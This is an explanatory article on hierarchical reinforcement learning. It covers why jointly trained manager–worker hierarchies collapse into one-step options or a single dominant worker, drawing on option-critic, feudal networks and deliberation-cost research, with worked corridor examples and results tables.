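# Why jointly trained hierarchies lose their intended division of labor

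## What is a manager–worker hierarchy, and what counts as its collapse?

A manager–worker hierarchy is a learning system with policies at two or more levels. The high-level policy, the manager, chooses a subtask, a goal or a worker. The lower-level policies, the workers, select the individual actions that carry out that choice. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Many systems that combine several language models have the same structure, with an orchestrator or planner as the manager and subagents as the workers.

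A manager–worker hierarchy has collapsed when it keeps its levels but no longer divides the work as its designers intended. For example, the manager may end up picking every action, or one worker may end up doing the whole task.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop. At each time step, the agent (the program that learns) observes the *state* of its environment and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses a standard small example, the four-rooms grid. The state is the cell where the agent stands, the actions are up, down, left and right, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With probability 1/3, the agent moves in a direction other than the one it chose.

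The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value used for four rooms, the same reward gives a return of about 0.39 if the agent reaches the goal on the tenth step and about 0.14 if it does so on the twentieth, so the shorter path scores higher.

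A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. The value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. The action's *advantage* is its value minus the state's value.

When the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, a *policy gradient* method works out which small change in $\theta$ would raise the expected return fastest, and makes a step in that direction:

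$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, q(s,a)$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $d(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$ (with later visits discounted), and $q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in that state. Roughly, the higher the return that tends to follow an action, the more the update raises that action's probability.

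Learning gets hard when reward arrives only after several hundred actions. The agent must first find the reward by chance, then work out which actions earned it, a problem known as credit assignment. Hierarchy is one response to both difficulties.

### Managers that choose options

An option is a worker policy with its own rule for when to stop. Sutton and colleagues define it by three parts: the states in which it may start, the policy that picks actions while it runs, and a termination probability $\beta(s)$, the chance that it stops in state $s$. For example, an option for opening a door may start wherever there is a door. Its policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and the option stops once the door is open. The manager picks an option, the option runs until it stops, and the manager picks again.

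The termination probability $\beta$ determines how long an option runs before the manager chooses again. If $\beta$ is 0.1 in every state, the option lasts ten steps on average. If $\beta$ is 1 everywhere, it lasts exactly one step, and in this framework an ordinary action is a one-step option. A hierarchy therefore gradually becomes a flat agent, meaning one without levels, as $\beta$ rises. This matters when the system learns $\beta$.

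The 1999 experiments used eight hand-built options, two per room, each of which walks to one of the room's two hallways. When the values of cells were computed by repeated sweeps over the grid, single moves spread accurate values outward from the goal by only one cell per sweep. With the hallway options, every cell had an accurate value after two sweeps. Agents that learned by trial and error also reached the goal much sooner with these options, even in their first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent with only the hallway options did worse in the long run than agents that could also choose single moves, because it could reach the goal only by chance on its way between hallways.

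### Managers that set goals

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton had the manager set a goal and the worker earn reward for reaching it. They divided a maze into quarters, and each quarter into quarters again, with a manager for every region at every level. A manager could order its worker to move to a neighboring region or to search for the maze's goal inside the current one.

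Two rules governed the levels. Under *reward hiding*, a worker is rewarded only for carrying out its order, even when the order was a mistake, and gets nothing for satisfying its manager's own goal in some other way. Workers can therefore become competent before the system has ever reached the final goal. Under *information hiding*, each level sees the maze only in the detail it needs for its own choices, and a worker does not see the task its manager received from above.

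On a maze of 32 by 32 cells, this system was slower at first than ordinary flat learning because it wasted many moves on orders it could not yet carry out. Later it learned much faster, though the paper advises care in reading the curves because little effort went into tuning either method. The paper also notes that a worker with access to the task one level further up could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But if every worker had such access, each would face a problem as large as the original, and the hierarchy would have no point.

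*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) carried the idea over to neural networks. Its manager outputs a direction in a learned state space, which specifies how the state should change over the next ten steps. The worker gets a local reward, meaning one for its own assigned part, which grows as the actual change aligns with that direction. The worker also receives the task reward, so this is a weaker form of reward hiding. Researchers call such designs goal-conditioned because a single worker policy takes the goal as an extra input.

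Researchers hoped for much the same benefits from options and from goals. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) describe these benefits in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field. An agent that commits to a course of action explores more ground than one that reconsiders at every step. A few high-level decisions are easier to credit or blame than hundreds of small ones. A worker that can open doors is also useful in the next task. A person can follow a robot's behavior more easily as "reach the stairs" than as a series of forces at its joints, though only while the label matches what the worker does. But according to the overview, finding a good hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the problem without one.

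### Joint, staged and frozen training

In many early designs, a person decided how to divide the labor. Hierarchical abstract machines, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts among the field's early frameworks, restrict the agent's policy to a hand-designed controller. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) notes that the trend since then has been to learn options end to end, using a single task reward.

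*Joint training* updates the manager and workers at the same time, usually with a shared reward. The standard example is option-critic, introduced in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016). The designer sets only the number of options, and the task reward shapes what each option does, when it stops, and when the manager picks it. A shared reward that depends only on whether the whole task succeeded is an *outcome reward*.

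Both levels can be updated at once but learn from different signals. In FeUdal Networks, the manager learns from the task reward alone, the worker learns from a mixture of rewards, and no gradient passes between them. Vezhnevets and colleagues blocked the gradient deliberately. They argue that if the worker's gradients had trained the manager, the goals would have lost their meaning and become just more internal variables of the network.

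*Training in stages* trains one level before the other. Klissarov and colleagues describe a common version in which the workers learn first, while a stand-in for the manager chooses among them at random. The real manager learns later, once the workers are competent.

*Freezing* a level means holding its parameters fixed while the other level learns. The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from simulated locomotion, in which a low-level "spinal" network learns basic movements on simple tasks and the designers then freeze it. Staged training often ends with the workers frozen. If the designers instead let the workers learn again in the last stage, that stage is joint training, with any risks that brings.

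### The forms of collapse

If the eight hallway options in four rooms kept learning alongside their manager, they could become *one-step options*, which stop after a single cell. The manager might then alternate between the options for the east and north hallways, choosing every step of the path itself.

Conversely, the option for the east hallway might become a *dominant worker*, a policy that walks to the goal from any cell and never stops, while the other seven options go unused. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe these two outcomes as the trivial solutions that options tend toward when they learn end to end. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, show a dominant worker on a map by coloring each point of a path according to the option in charge. The healthy path has three colors, and the collapsed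 path has only one.

An *idle worker* is harder to spot because control does pass to it. Suppose a manager gives its worker a complete, ordered list of cells to cross as its goal, and the worker replays the list. The worker runs for many steps but contributes almost nothing. In a team of language models, the equivalent would be a subagent that returns the manager's own draft with a few words changed. The term for such a subagent in the literature on agent teams is "lazy agent".

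Finally, a worker may *ignore its instructions*. For example, the manager might send it north in one episode and east in the next, but the worker heads straight for the exit both times because the task reward is there. FeUdal Networks guard against this by multiplying the worker's output by an encoding of the recent goals. The encoding has no constant term, so it can never become a fixed non-zero vector, which is the only way the worker could ignore the goals. This guarantees that goals have some influence on the worker's actions, but not that the agent moves in the direction they specify.

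Applying any of these labels requires some idea of what the split was for. An option that stops after one step at a junction may be working as intended, and a task that needs only one skill will use only one worker. Collapse is also a matter of degree, since options that last two steps on average are not much better than options that last one.

### Collapse, instability and the score

Non-stationarity, another well-known problem in joint training, is easy to confuse with collapse. Each level learns against the other's current behavior, which keeps changing. An order that failed earlier in training, when the worker was less skilled, might succeed now, but the manager's stored experience still records the failure. Klissarov and colleagues treat this as one of the main difficulties of the field. One remedy they describe, from the HIRO algorithm, replaces each old order in the stored experience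 with the one most likely to make the current worker act as the record shows. This kind of instability keeps learning from settling, whereas a collapsed system may have settled very well, because once one worker does everything, little else is changing to disturb its learning.

A collapsed hierarchy can still score well. Johnson and Weitzenfeld point out that an agent whose options have shrunk to single actions is essentially a standard reinforcement learner, as is an agent with one option that never ends, and a standard reinforcement learner can perform very well. Sutton and colleagues had already remarked that single actions can, in the end, achieve everything that options can. This doesn't predict how well any particular collapsed system will perform, but it does mean that a good score isn't proof that the roles are intact. A poor score isn't proof of collapse either. The agent with only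 hallway options kept its division of labor intact because its options were fixed, yet it lost to agents that could take single steps.

The problem is old for the field and has outlasted the first fixes. Bacon and colleagues noticed options getting shorter in their original experiments and added a small term to discourage stopping. Later work justified such a term as a deliberation cost, a penalty applied each time an option stops and the manager must choose again. Researchers still have to set the size of the penalty for each environment, and Klissarov and colleagues conclude that more general solutions to option degeneracy, their term for one-step options and dominant workers, remain an open area of research. Work on option-critic was still appearing in September 2026, when *When Do Options Help?* (2026) named two problems in its subtitle, "policy necrosis" and "redundant coverage".

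## Why does task reward alone not fix who does what?

Task reward depends only on what the whole system does in its environment. Many divisions of labor produce the same behavior, so they earn the same return. Training on that return alone therefore does not favor the division the designers intended.

### Why a flat policy is good enough

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. If the process is fully observed, meaning the agent sees the whole state, past events add nothing useful. By a classic theorem, some flat policy, which looks at the current state and picks one action at a time, is then optimal. A hierarchy in this setting can't represent better behavior than a flat policy can, as Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) note in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work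 So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*

Wan and Sutton (2022), in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*, prove that the best return with options equals the best return without them. Any manager and set of options together produce one action after another, so they amount to a flat policy, though one whose choices may depend on the past. No such policy beats the optimal flat policy. Their manager may also pick single actions, so it can match the optimal flat policy by choosing every action itself and never using its learned options, which means that a collapsed hierarchy can still get the best possible return.

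The tie holds only if the workers are free to learn whatever the task rewards. In *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) study workers that each maximize a fixed local reward, and note that the best hierarchical policy then usually differs from the best flat one. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, which a flexible low-level policy could have pushed and jiggled. In such a case, breaking the intended split earns more task reward.

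### Three ways down a corridor

Take a corridor that is eight steps long, with a door halfway. The agent earns 1 for reaching the far end and nothing before that, without discounting. The designers want one option that walks to the door and another that walks from the door to the goal. Two collapsed designs do equally well:

| Design | What the options do | Manager's decisions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
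| Intended hierarchy | One walks to the door, the other from the door to the goal | 2 | 1 |
| One-step options | Each walks one step and stops | 8 | 1 |
| Single option | One walks the whole corridor | 1 | 1 |

Control can return to the manager, or not, at each of the seven cells between start and goal, which gives $2^7 = 128$ ways to cut the walk into stretches. All of them earn a reward of 1, but only one cuts the walk at the door and nowhere else.

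As long as every option walks forward, termination probabilities between 0 and 1 do not change the return either. The gradient of the return with respect to these probabilities is then zero, so a policy gradient method gets no signal about where an option should stop. If the probabilities change anyway, the cause is something other than the true return, such as errors in the estimated values.

Discounting doesn't break the tie. With $\gamma = 0.9$, all three designs earn about 0.48, because discounting depends on the number of steps in the corridor, not the number of decisions the manager makes. A penalty for each decision would break the tie, but in favor of the single option.

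### One task or several

Wan and Sutton add a penalty for decisions. They want options that reduce the computation needed for planning, which means computing a good policy from a model of the environment. Their objective is the return minus a constant times the number of options the agent has to consider during an episode, summed over all tasks. They point out that with only one task, the best option is the whole solution. The manager picks it once and has nothing left to decide, but the option is of little use for anything else.

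Nothing in the corridor makes the door a good place to stop, but that would change if some tasks required the agent to turn there. In Wan and Sutton's example, a hallway joins two rooms, and all four tasks require passing through it. The agent can make single moves and learn one option. The best option takes the agent through the hallway and stops at the first cell beyond it. Stopping in the hallway would add a decision to every task, and continuing past that cell would take the agent the wrong way for some tasks.

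They also tested the objective in a four-room grid with 20 training goals and two options to learn. One learned option circled the rooms clockwise and the other counterclockwise, and both stopped at room entrances, much like a pair the researchers had designed by hand. On 16 new goals, the best learned options needed no more planning than the hand-designed pair.

Wan and Sutton's theorem still holds when there are several tasks. Their proof covers each task separately, so a manager that knows the task and can pick single actions still reaches the optimum in every task. A shared option is preferable here because it reduces the computation needed for planning.

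Kuric and van Hoof (2022), in *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning*, limit learning time instead. They consider options good if a manager can quickly learn a new task with them. In the inner loop of training, only the manager learns, and it gets a few updates on each task. The outer loop then changes the options to increase the return after those updates.

The best places for options to stop depend on how many options there are as well as on the tasks. In one example, four tasks share a starting point but have different goals. With four options, each option can solve one task from start to finish. With three, some stretch of path has to serve more than one task, so one option must hand over partway. With two, the options have to stop more often and tend to become shorter.

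This objective works against both one-step options and a dominant worker, where a single option handles every task. One-step options leave the manager too much to learn in a few updates. A single option would have to take the same action in a given place even when the tasks require different actions. But this is only true if the worker can't tell which task it is in. A worker that sees the goal could solve all four tasks alone.

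Kuric and van Hoof tested the method on Taxi, a grid world where the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination without seeing where either is. They trained on 48 combinations of start, passenger and destination, and tested on 12 others. Their method reached an average return of −0.315. An option-learning agent trained from scratch on the test tasks took more than 200 episodes to overtake their method, and eventually reached −0.284.

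In one variant of Kuric and van Hoof's method, the workers adapted to each task along with the manager, so they could learn what the manager was supposed to learn. This variant scored almost as well as the main method in Taxi, but in mazes with a simulated four-legged robot it was the worst of the methods that had trained on related tasks. The weaker division of labor therefore showed up in the score only in the harder environment. Kuric and van Hoof also started the manager with an equal chance of picking each worker, partly so that it would use them more evenly, which means the reward wasn't the only thing keeping several workers in use.

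### Where the gains from hierarchy came from

If flat policies can be optimal, the success of hierarchical agents must come from something about learning. Nachum and colleagues investigated what that is using four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot: walking around a U-shaped corridor, pushing an obstacle aside to reach a target, pushing a small block to a target, and pushing a block through a maze. Hierarchical methods such as HIRO did well on these tasks, while flat agents made almost no progress in ten million steps.

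A manager's actions last longer than ordinary ones and are more meaningful (for example, choosing a place to walk to). Either property could help the agent learn from its experience or collect better experience, so there are four possible benefits. Nachum and colleagues separated these benefits in three steps.

First, they varied how long the manager's actions lasted, separately for learning and for collecting experience. HIRO normally uses ten steps for both. For learning, one-step actions greatly reduced performance on two tasks, but among multi-step actions, longer ones brought no clear gain. For collecting experience, longer actions helped on three of the four tasks. Yet even with one-step actions, the hierarchy often made progress where flat agents made none.

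Next, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchy, with 30% of its training data from the hierarchy's experience and 70% from its own. It performed about as well as the hierarchy on three tasks and slightly worse in the U-shaped corridor. It needed multi-step rewards to do this, where each update uses the rewards from several consecutive steps. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but without the hierarchy's experience still failed.

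Finally, they removed the manager. In one version, control switched at random between a flat agent that pursued the task and another that walked to random places. In the other, it switched at random among five flat agents that all pursued the task. Each version matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks.

Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration, though they don't quantify the share. Multi-step rewards also mattered, but a flat agent can use those too. Apart from helping exploration, the more meaningful actions had a negligible effect on learning. Using separate networks for each policy helped consistently, both in HIRO and in the versions without a manager.

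Exploration helps during training, but a flat policy can then learn the same behavior from the same experience, so good performance can't be relied on to keep the roles in place. The study covered only managers that act at fixed intervals and goals in a hand-chosen form, and it did not test transfer between tasks.

Exploration can't fully explain the advantage of hierarchies either. In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) studied offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset without exploring. On one maze task, a hierarchical method reached the goal 90% of the time and a standard flat method 16%. A flat method that used nearby subgoals to judge actions reached 55%. They think the hierarchical method does better because it is hard to tell which of two actions is better for a distant goal, and because the data contain more examples of good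 actions for nearby goals. They then trained a worker on nearby goals and used it to teach a single flat policy. Across 20 datasets, this policy matched or beat the other methods they compared, including the hierarchical one, so here too an agent without levels gained the hierarchy's advantage.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern with far more data. None of four standard offline methods solved all four simulated robot tasks, even with a billion recorded steps, and larger networks didn't fix this. Methods that shortened the horizon, meaning the number of steps over which the agent must learn, did much better. Some of these used multi-step rewards without a manager. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon by training on fixed-length segments can make optimal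 policies impossible to tell apart from worse ones, even with unlimited data.

### Choosing a worker and staying with it

In *Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and colleagues (2020) separated the benefit of choosing among workers from that of letting the chosen worker run for a while. They used similar training methods to compare a flat policy, a mixture policy and a policy with options. In the mixture policy, the manager chooses a worker at every step. This provides action abstraction, because the manager chooses among behaviors rather than individual actions. Options add temporal abstraction because they can keep running over multiple steps.

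The tasks included catching a ball in a cup and stacking blocks with a simulated robot arm, partly from camera images. The mixture policy beat the flat one on all but the simplest tasks, and the agent with options did better still, especially at stacking. A mixture policy has the same form as a hierarchy with one-step options, so a hierarchy whose options shrink to one step may still keep some benefit of having several workers. All three agents also trained on easier related tasks, which gave the workers behaviors to share.

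Wulfmeier and colleagues then limited how often the agent could switch options. The limit made little difference when manager and workers learned together from scratch, but it helped considerably when the workers had already learned the easier tasks and the agent then trained on only the hardest one. They suspect that finding options that both solve a task and run for a long time can be harder than just solving the task.

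### When the split does change the return

Under *partial observability*, task reward can favor one division of labor over others, because the theorem about flat policies assumes that the agent sees the whole state. Suppose the corridor agent starts at the door, has to touch the far wall and come back, and sees only which cell it is in. In the cells between, it should walk forward on the way out and back on the way home. A flat policy without memory has only one rule per cell, so it can't walk this route directly. Neither can a single option, or one-step options whose manager also sees only the cell. Two options, one to the wall and one back to the door, can do it, because the running option determines the direction. This advantage is provable, but hierarchy isn't necessary, since a flat policy with one bit of memory would do just as well.

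Limited memory and computation matter most when there are many related tasks. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) analyzes a ring of $N$ locations with one task for reaching each. To solve all the tasks, a flat method has to store on the order of $N^2$ values, while a hierarchy that reuses its parts needs on the order of $N \log N$. For a thousand locations, that is roughly a million values against ten thousand, ignoring constant factors. This is a mathematical result about the ring. Klissarov and colleagues' broader claim, that hierarchy suits long tasks with shared structure and adds little on a single narrow one, is a judgment from the literature rather than a theorem. Language-model agents face a similar constraint because each can process only a limited amount of text at once.

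*Limited experience* matters too, because a good division of labor can reduce the amount of data needed. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how much data a manager needs:

$$N^{\text{high}} \propto \frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{G}|\,|\Omega|}{(1-\gamma^n)^3\,\epsilon^2}$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$, $|\mathcal{G}|$ and $|\Omega|$ are the numbers of states, goals and options, $n$ is how many steps each option runs, and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same number of options, going from one-step to ten-step options cuts this estimate by a factor of about 870. With $n = 1$, the hierarchy needs about as much data as a flat policy, so one-step options can lose the data advantage even when they don't reduce the best possible return. But if the options have to cover every possible sequence of actions, the hierarchy needs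 more data than a flat policy.

Jonsson and colleagues prove a result about a manager and workers that learn in parallel. They assume that each worker's local reward determines where the worker should end up, and that a worker with a nearly optimal local score ends up in nearly the right places. For tasks with a single distant reward, their upper bound on the number of training episodes is then lower than the bound for a comparable flat algorithm by a factor equal to the number of high-level states. That factor would be four for a building with four rooms that work alike. These bounds are guarantees, not measurements of actual learning times. The workers also receive fixed local rewards, so the theorem doesn't show that task reward alone would produce such a division of labor.

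*Latency* breaks the tie when the environment doesn't wait for the agent to decide. If the agent had five seconds to finish the corridor, and each manager decision took one second while the steps took almost no time, one-step options would fail and the other two designs would succeed. But Klissarov and colleagues note that an agent that decides less often may respond too late when conditions change, and how often it should decide is an empirical question.

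Unequal skills can fix part of the split. If only one worker can open the corridor door, that worker has to be in control there, though either could walk the rest of the way. This constraint lasts only as long as the difference in skill. Under joint training, the other worker may learn to open the door too, unless it lacks something training can't supply, such as a key.

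## Why do learned options shrink to single steps, and does charging for switches stop it?

The rule that option-critic uses to train termination pushes options toward single steps. Bacon and colleagues said shrinking was to be expected, since single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process. That explains why options can shrink without any loss of task reward, but not why they do, because by the same reasoning one option could just as well grow until it never stops.

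### How option-critic learns

Option-critic trains a manager, a policy for each option and a termination function for each option. It also trains a critic, which estimates the values that the other parts learn from. One of these is $Q(s,o)$, the return the agent can expect if option $o$ is running in state $s$. Another is $V(s)$, the return it can expect if the manager chooses afresh in $s$. Each time step then goes as follows:

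1. The running option picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state $s'$.
2. The critic moves its estimate for that action toward the reward plus the discounted value of $s'$.
3. A policy gradient step makes the option more likely to pick actions that lead to high returns.
4. Another gradient step changes the option's termination probability in $s'$.
5. The option stops with that probability. If it does, the manager picks the next option, usually the one with the highest estimated value.

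Both gradients follow the return of the whole task, so no option has a subgoal of its own.

The termination step depends on what the agent can expect when it arrives in $s'$. With probability $\beta_o(s')$ the option stops and the manager chooses again, and otherwise the option continues. The value on arrival is therefore

$$U(o,s') = \bigl(1-\beta_o(s')\bigr)\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

If $\beta$ rises slightly, $U$ changes in proportion to $V(s') - Q(s',o)$. This is the negative of the option's advantage, $A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$. The *termination gradient* therefore moves $\beta$ against the advantage. If $\vartheta$ stands for the parameters of the termination function, each update is proportional to

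$$-\frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,A(s',o)$$

Suppose the running option is worth 9.8 and the manager would pick the best option, which is worth 10.0. Then $A = -0.2$, and the termination probability rises. This increases the return, since the arrival value is 9.82 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 10.0 at $\beta = 1$.

### A push in one direction

If the manager always takes the best option, $V$ is the maximum of the option values, so the advantage is zero for the best option and negative for every other. Updates therefore raise the termination probability whenever the running option is not the best, and they never lower it, even when the running option is the best. *When Do Options Help?* points out that this drift toward termination comes from the objective itself.

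Errors in the value estimates also push options toward terminating early. Suppose two options are both truly worth 10, but the critic's estimate for each is 9.9 or 10.1 with equal chance. In a quarter of cases, the running option looks worse by 0.2, and its termination probability rises. In another quarter, it looks better by 0.2, but its advantage is zero, so its termination probability doesn't change. The average advantage is −0.05, though the options are equally good. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, name this kind of noise as one reason options collapse.

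If the manager instead chooses at random, with better options more likely, $V$ is the average of the option values weighted by the manager's choice probabilities, so an option can be worth more than $V$. For example, if the manager picks the options worth 9.8 and 10.0 equally often, $V$ is 9.9. The better option has an advantage of +0.1, so its termination probability falls, while the worse option's rises. With this manager, the errors in the noise example cancel out on average.

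But this protection fades as the manager learns. Once it picks the better option 95% of the time, $V$ is 9.99, so the better option's advantage is only +0.01, compared with −0.19 for the worse one. Bacon and colleagues derived the termination gradient for the averaged $V$, but their manager picked the highest-valued option most of the time, which brings $V$ close to the maximum.

### Does shrinking hurt performance?

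*When Do Options Help?* analyzes the stopping rule that these updates push toward, which is to stop unless the running option is worth more than $V$. If the manager and the stopping rule use the same value estimates, and the manager always picks the highest-valued option, the rule stops the option at every step. The agent then behaves exactly as it would if termination were untrained and every option ended after one action.

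The stopping rule can do harm when it doesn't account for the manager's exploration. In the paper's example, one option pays 1 with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise, while the other always pays 1/2. With probability 1/16, the better option pays nothing on its first two tries, which leaves its estimated value at zero. The manager gives a bonus to rarely tried options, so it would eventually try the better one again, but the stopping rule compares only the estimates, 1/2 and 0, and keeps the worse option running forever. If options always stopped after one step, the manager could correct the estimate. The paper also gives a case in which the rule helps, because the running option is the best and further exploration would be a waste.

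In experiments on the four-room grid, the researchers compared learned termination with options that always stop after one step. They trained each version 350 times and then measured the expected number of steps to the goal, capped at 1,000:

| Number of options | Learned termination | Always one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962 | 963 |
| 2 | 821 | 822 |
| 4 | 377 | 384 |
| 8 | 117 | 122 |

Adding more options helped a great deal, but how long they ran made no clear difference. The researchers trace the gain to a flaw in how the options learned their actions. In about three fifths of the cells, a typical option's policy had locked onto a wrong action and stopped learning, which they call policy necrosis. Adding options did not improve any single option, but it reduced the chance that all of them were wrong in the same cell. In one version of the grid, the share of cells where every option was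 wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. When the researchers added random moves during training, a single option reached the goal in 36.5 steps.

So shrinking cost almost nothing in this environment, but the experiment can't show what long options would contribute in a task that needs them.

### Charging for each switch

To counter this, Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01 to the advantage in the termination update. With this margin and eight options, their agent beat DQN, a flat agent, in three of four Atari games. In *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), Harb, Bacon and colleagues gave a rationale for the margin and tested larger ones.

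The switching-cost model is based on bounded rationality, the idea that a good decision-maker accounts for the cost of its own thinking. In the model, continuing an option costs nothing, but each switch costs $\eta$. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step, its average cost per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\,\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.9$, that is about $0.11\,\eta$, whereas a one-step option costs the full $\eta$ per step.

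The derivation takes three steps. Harb and colleagues first set the goal of maximizing the return while keeping the total expected cost of switching below a limit. They then replace the limit with a penalty, so the agent maximizes its return minus $\eta$ times that cost. Finally, they note that the expected charge on arriving in a state is proportional to the chance that the option stops there. When they differentiate with respect to the termination parameters, the charge appears next to the advantage:

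$$-\frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,\bigl(A(s',o)+\eta\bigr)$$

In the earlier example, $A$ was −0.2. With a deliberation cost of 0.5, the term in brackets becomes +0.3, and the termination probability falls. The agent then stays with an option worth 9.8 although a better one is available, unless the gap exceeds 0.5. A deliberation cost of 0.01 would leave the term at −0.19, so the termination probability would still rise.

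The charge for switching has two versions. In one, the agent considers only the immediate charge for a switch, and the critic learns values from the task reward alone. Bacon and colleagues' margin works this way. In the other, the critic subtracts the charges from the reward, so its values also reflect likely later switches.

### Results in Atari games

Harb and colleagues tested both versions on four Atari games. They built option-critic into A3C, a method that trains on many copies of a game in parallel. A single convolutional network processed the screen image and fed its output to the option policies, the termination functions and the value estimates. The manager picked a random option 10% of the time and the highest-valued option otherwise. Training ran for up to 80 million frames.

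Without a penalty for switching options, the average termination probability quickly reached 100%, so every option lasted one step. Larger penalties lowered this probability by amounts that varied between games. In Amidar, where the player moves along a grid of paths, an agent with a penalty kept the same option along whole stretches of path and ended it at intersections.

The final scores were less orderly:

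| Charge | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.010, immediate cost | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.020, immediate cost | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.030, immediate cost | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| 0.005, future costs too | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| 0.010, future costs too | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| 0.015, future costs too | 650 | 3,500 | 416 | 14,275 |
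| 0.020, future costs too | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
| 0.025, future costs too | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| 0.030, future costs too | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |

In every game, at least one of the switching charges tested gave a higher score than no charge. The improvement was large in Hero and Asterix and small in Breakout. But in Asterix, raising the charge from 0.025 to 0.030 cut the score from 8,700 to 2,450. The results give one score per setting and no measure of spread, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

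The shrinking of options to single steps can't alone explain the poor score in Hero without a charge for switching. Flat A3C also chooses one action at a time, and Harb and colleagues quote a score of 28,766 for it, though from different starting positions. The charge may have helped the agent learn in some way other than by lengthening its options.

### How large should the charge be?

Whether a charge is large enough depends on the size of the values. If all rewards in the example were ten times larger, the options would be worth 98 and 100, and the advantage would be −2. A charge of 0.5 would raise it only to −1.5, so the termination probability would rise again.

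In *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained agents with two options on simulated walking and hopping. A manager chose between the options at random, in proportion to learned preferences. With a charge for switching, these agents learned faster than a flat agent in most environments, but a larger charge did not reliably bring a larger gain. The researchers attributed this to returns that differ in scale between environments and change during training, and suggested that the agent should learn the charge.

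The choice is less arbitrary when switching itself takes time. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applies option-critic inside a language model. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token, a short piece of text. If the experts don't all fit in fast memory, the system has to load them as needed, which takes time. Shen and Henderson treat each set of loaded experts as an option and train a small controller in every layer to decide when to change the set.

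A deliberation cost reduced how often gpt-oss-20b switched sets of experts, from over 50% of tokens to below 5%. The model kept up to 90% of its original accuracy on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Loading 16 of the 32 experts in each layer instead of all of them would save about 37% of the graphics memory. The people who run the model can weigh accuracy against memory and speed, and they don't need the sets of experts to match any intended roles.

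### The corridor with a charge

For an intended division of labor, the right number of switches matters less than where they happen. In the eight-step corridor with a door halfway, all three designs earned 1 when decisions were free. A charge of 0.02 per manager decision separates them:

| Design | Manager's decisions | Total charge | Return after charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended hierarchy | 2 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
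| One-step options | 8 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Single option | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The charge makes one-step options the worst design and the single option the best. Tuning the charge doesn't change which design is best, because with a charge of $c$ and $n$ decisions, the return is $1 - cn$, which is highest at $n = 1$ for any positive $c$. Harb and colleagues charge only when an option stops, so the manager's first choice incurs no charge, but this adds the same 0.02 to each design's return and leaves their order unchanged.

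The intended hierarchy earns the most only if switching at the door improves the return by more than the charge. Suppose the single option fails to get through the door one time in ten, while a specialist that takes over at the door never fails. After the charge, the single option then earns 0.88, the intended hierarchy still earns 0.96, and one-step options that use the specialist earn 0.84. In this case the charge removes the useless switches and keeps the useful one, but it can't create a useful boundary in a task that has none.

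The walking and hopping experiments show both situations. In the standard tasks, where the agent only has to move fast in one direction, it used one option to gain momentum at the start of an episode and the other for the rest of it. Klissarov and colleagues then put slippery blocks in the path of a hopping robot. In this task, the agent used one option on open ground and both to get past a block. Only the agent with options solved it. Even without a charge for switching, a manager can come to favor one worker because of how it selects and trains them.

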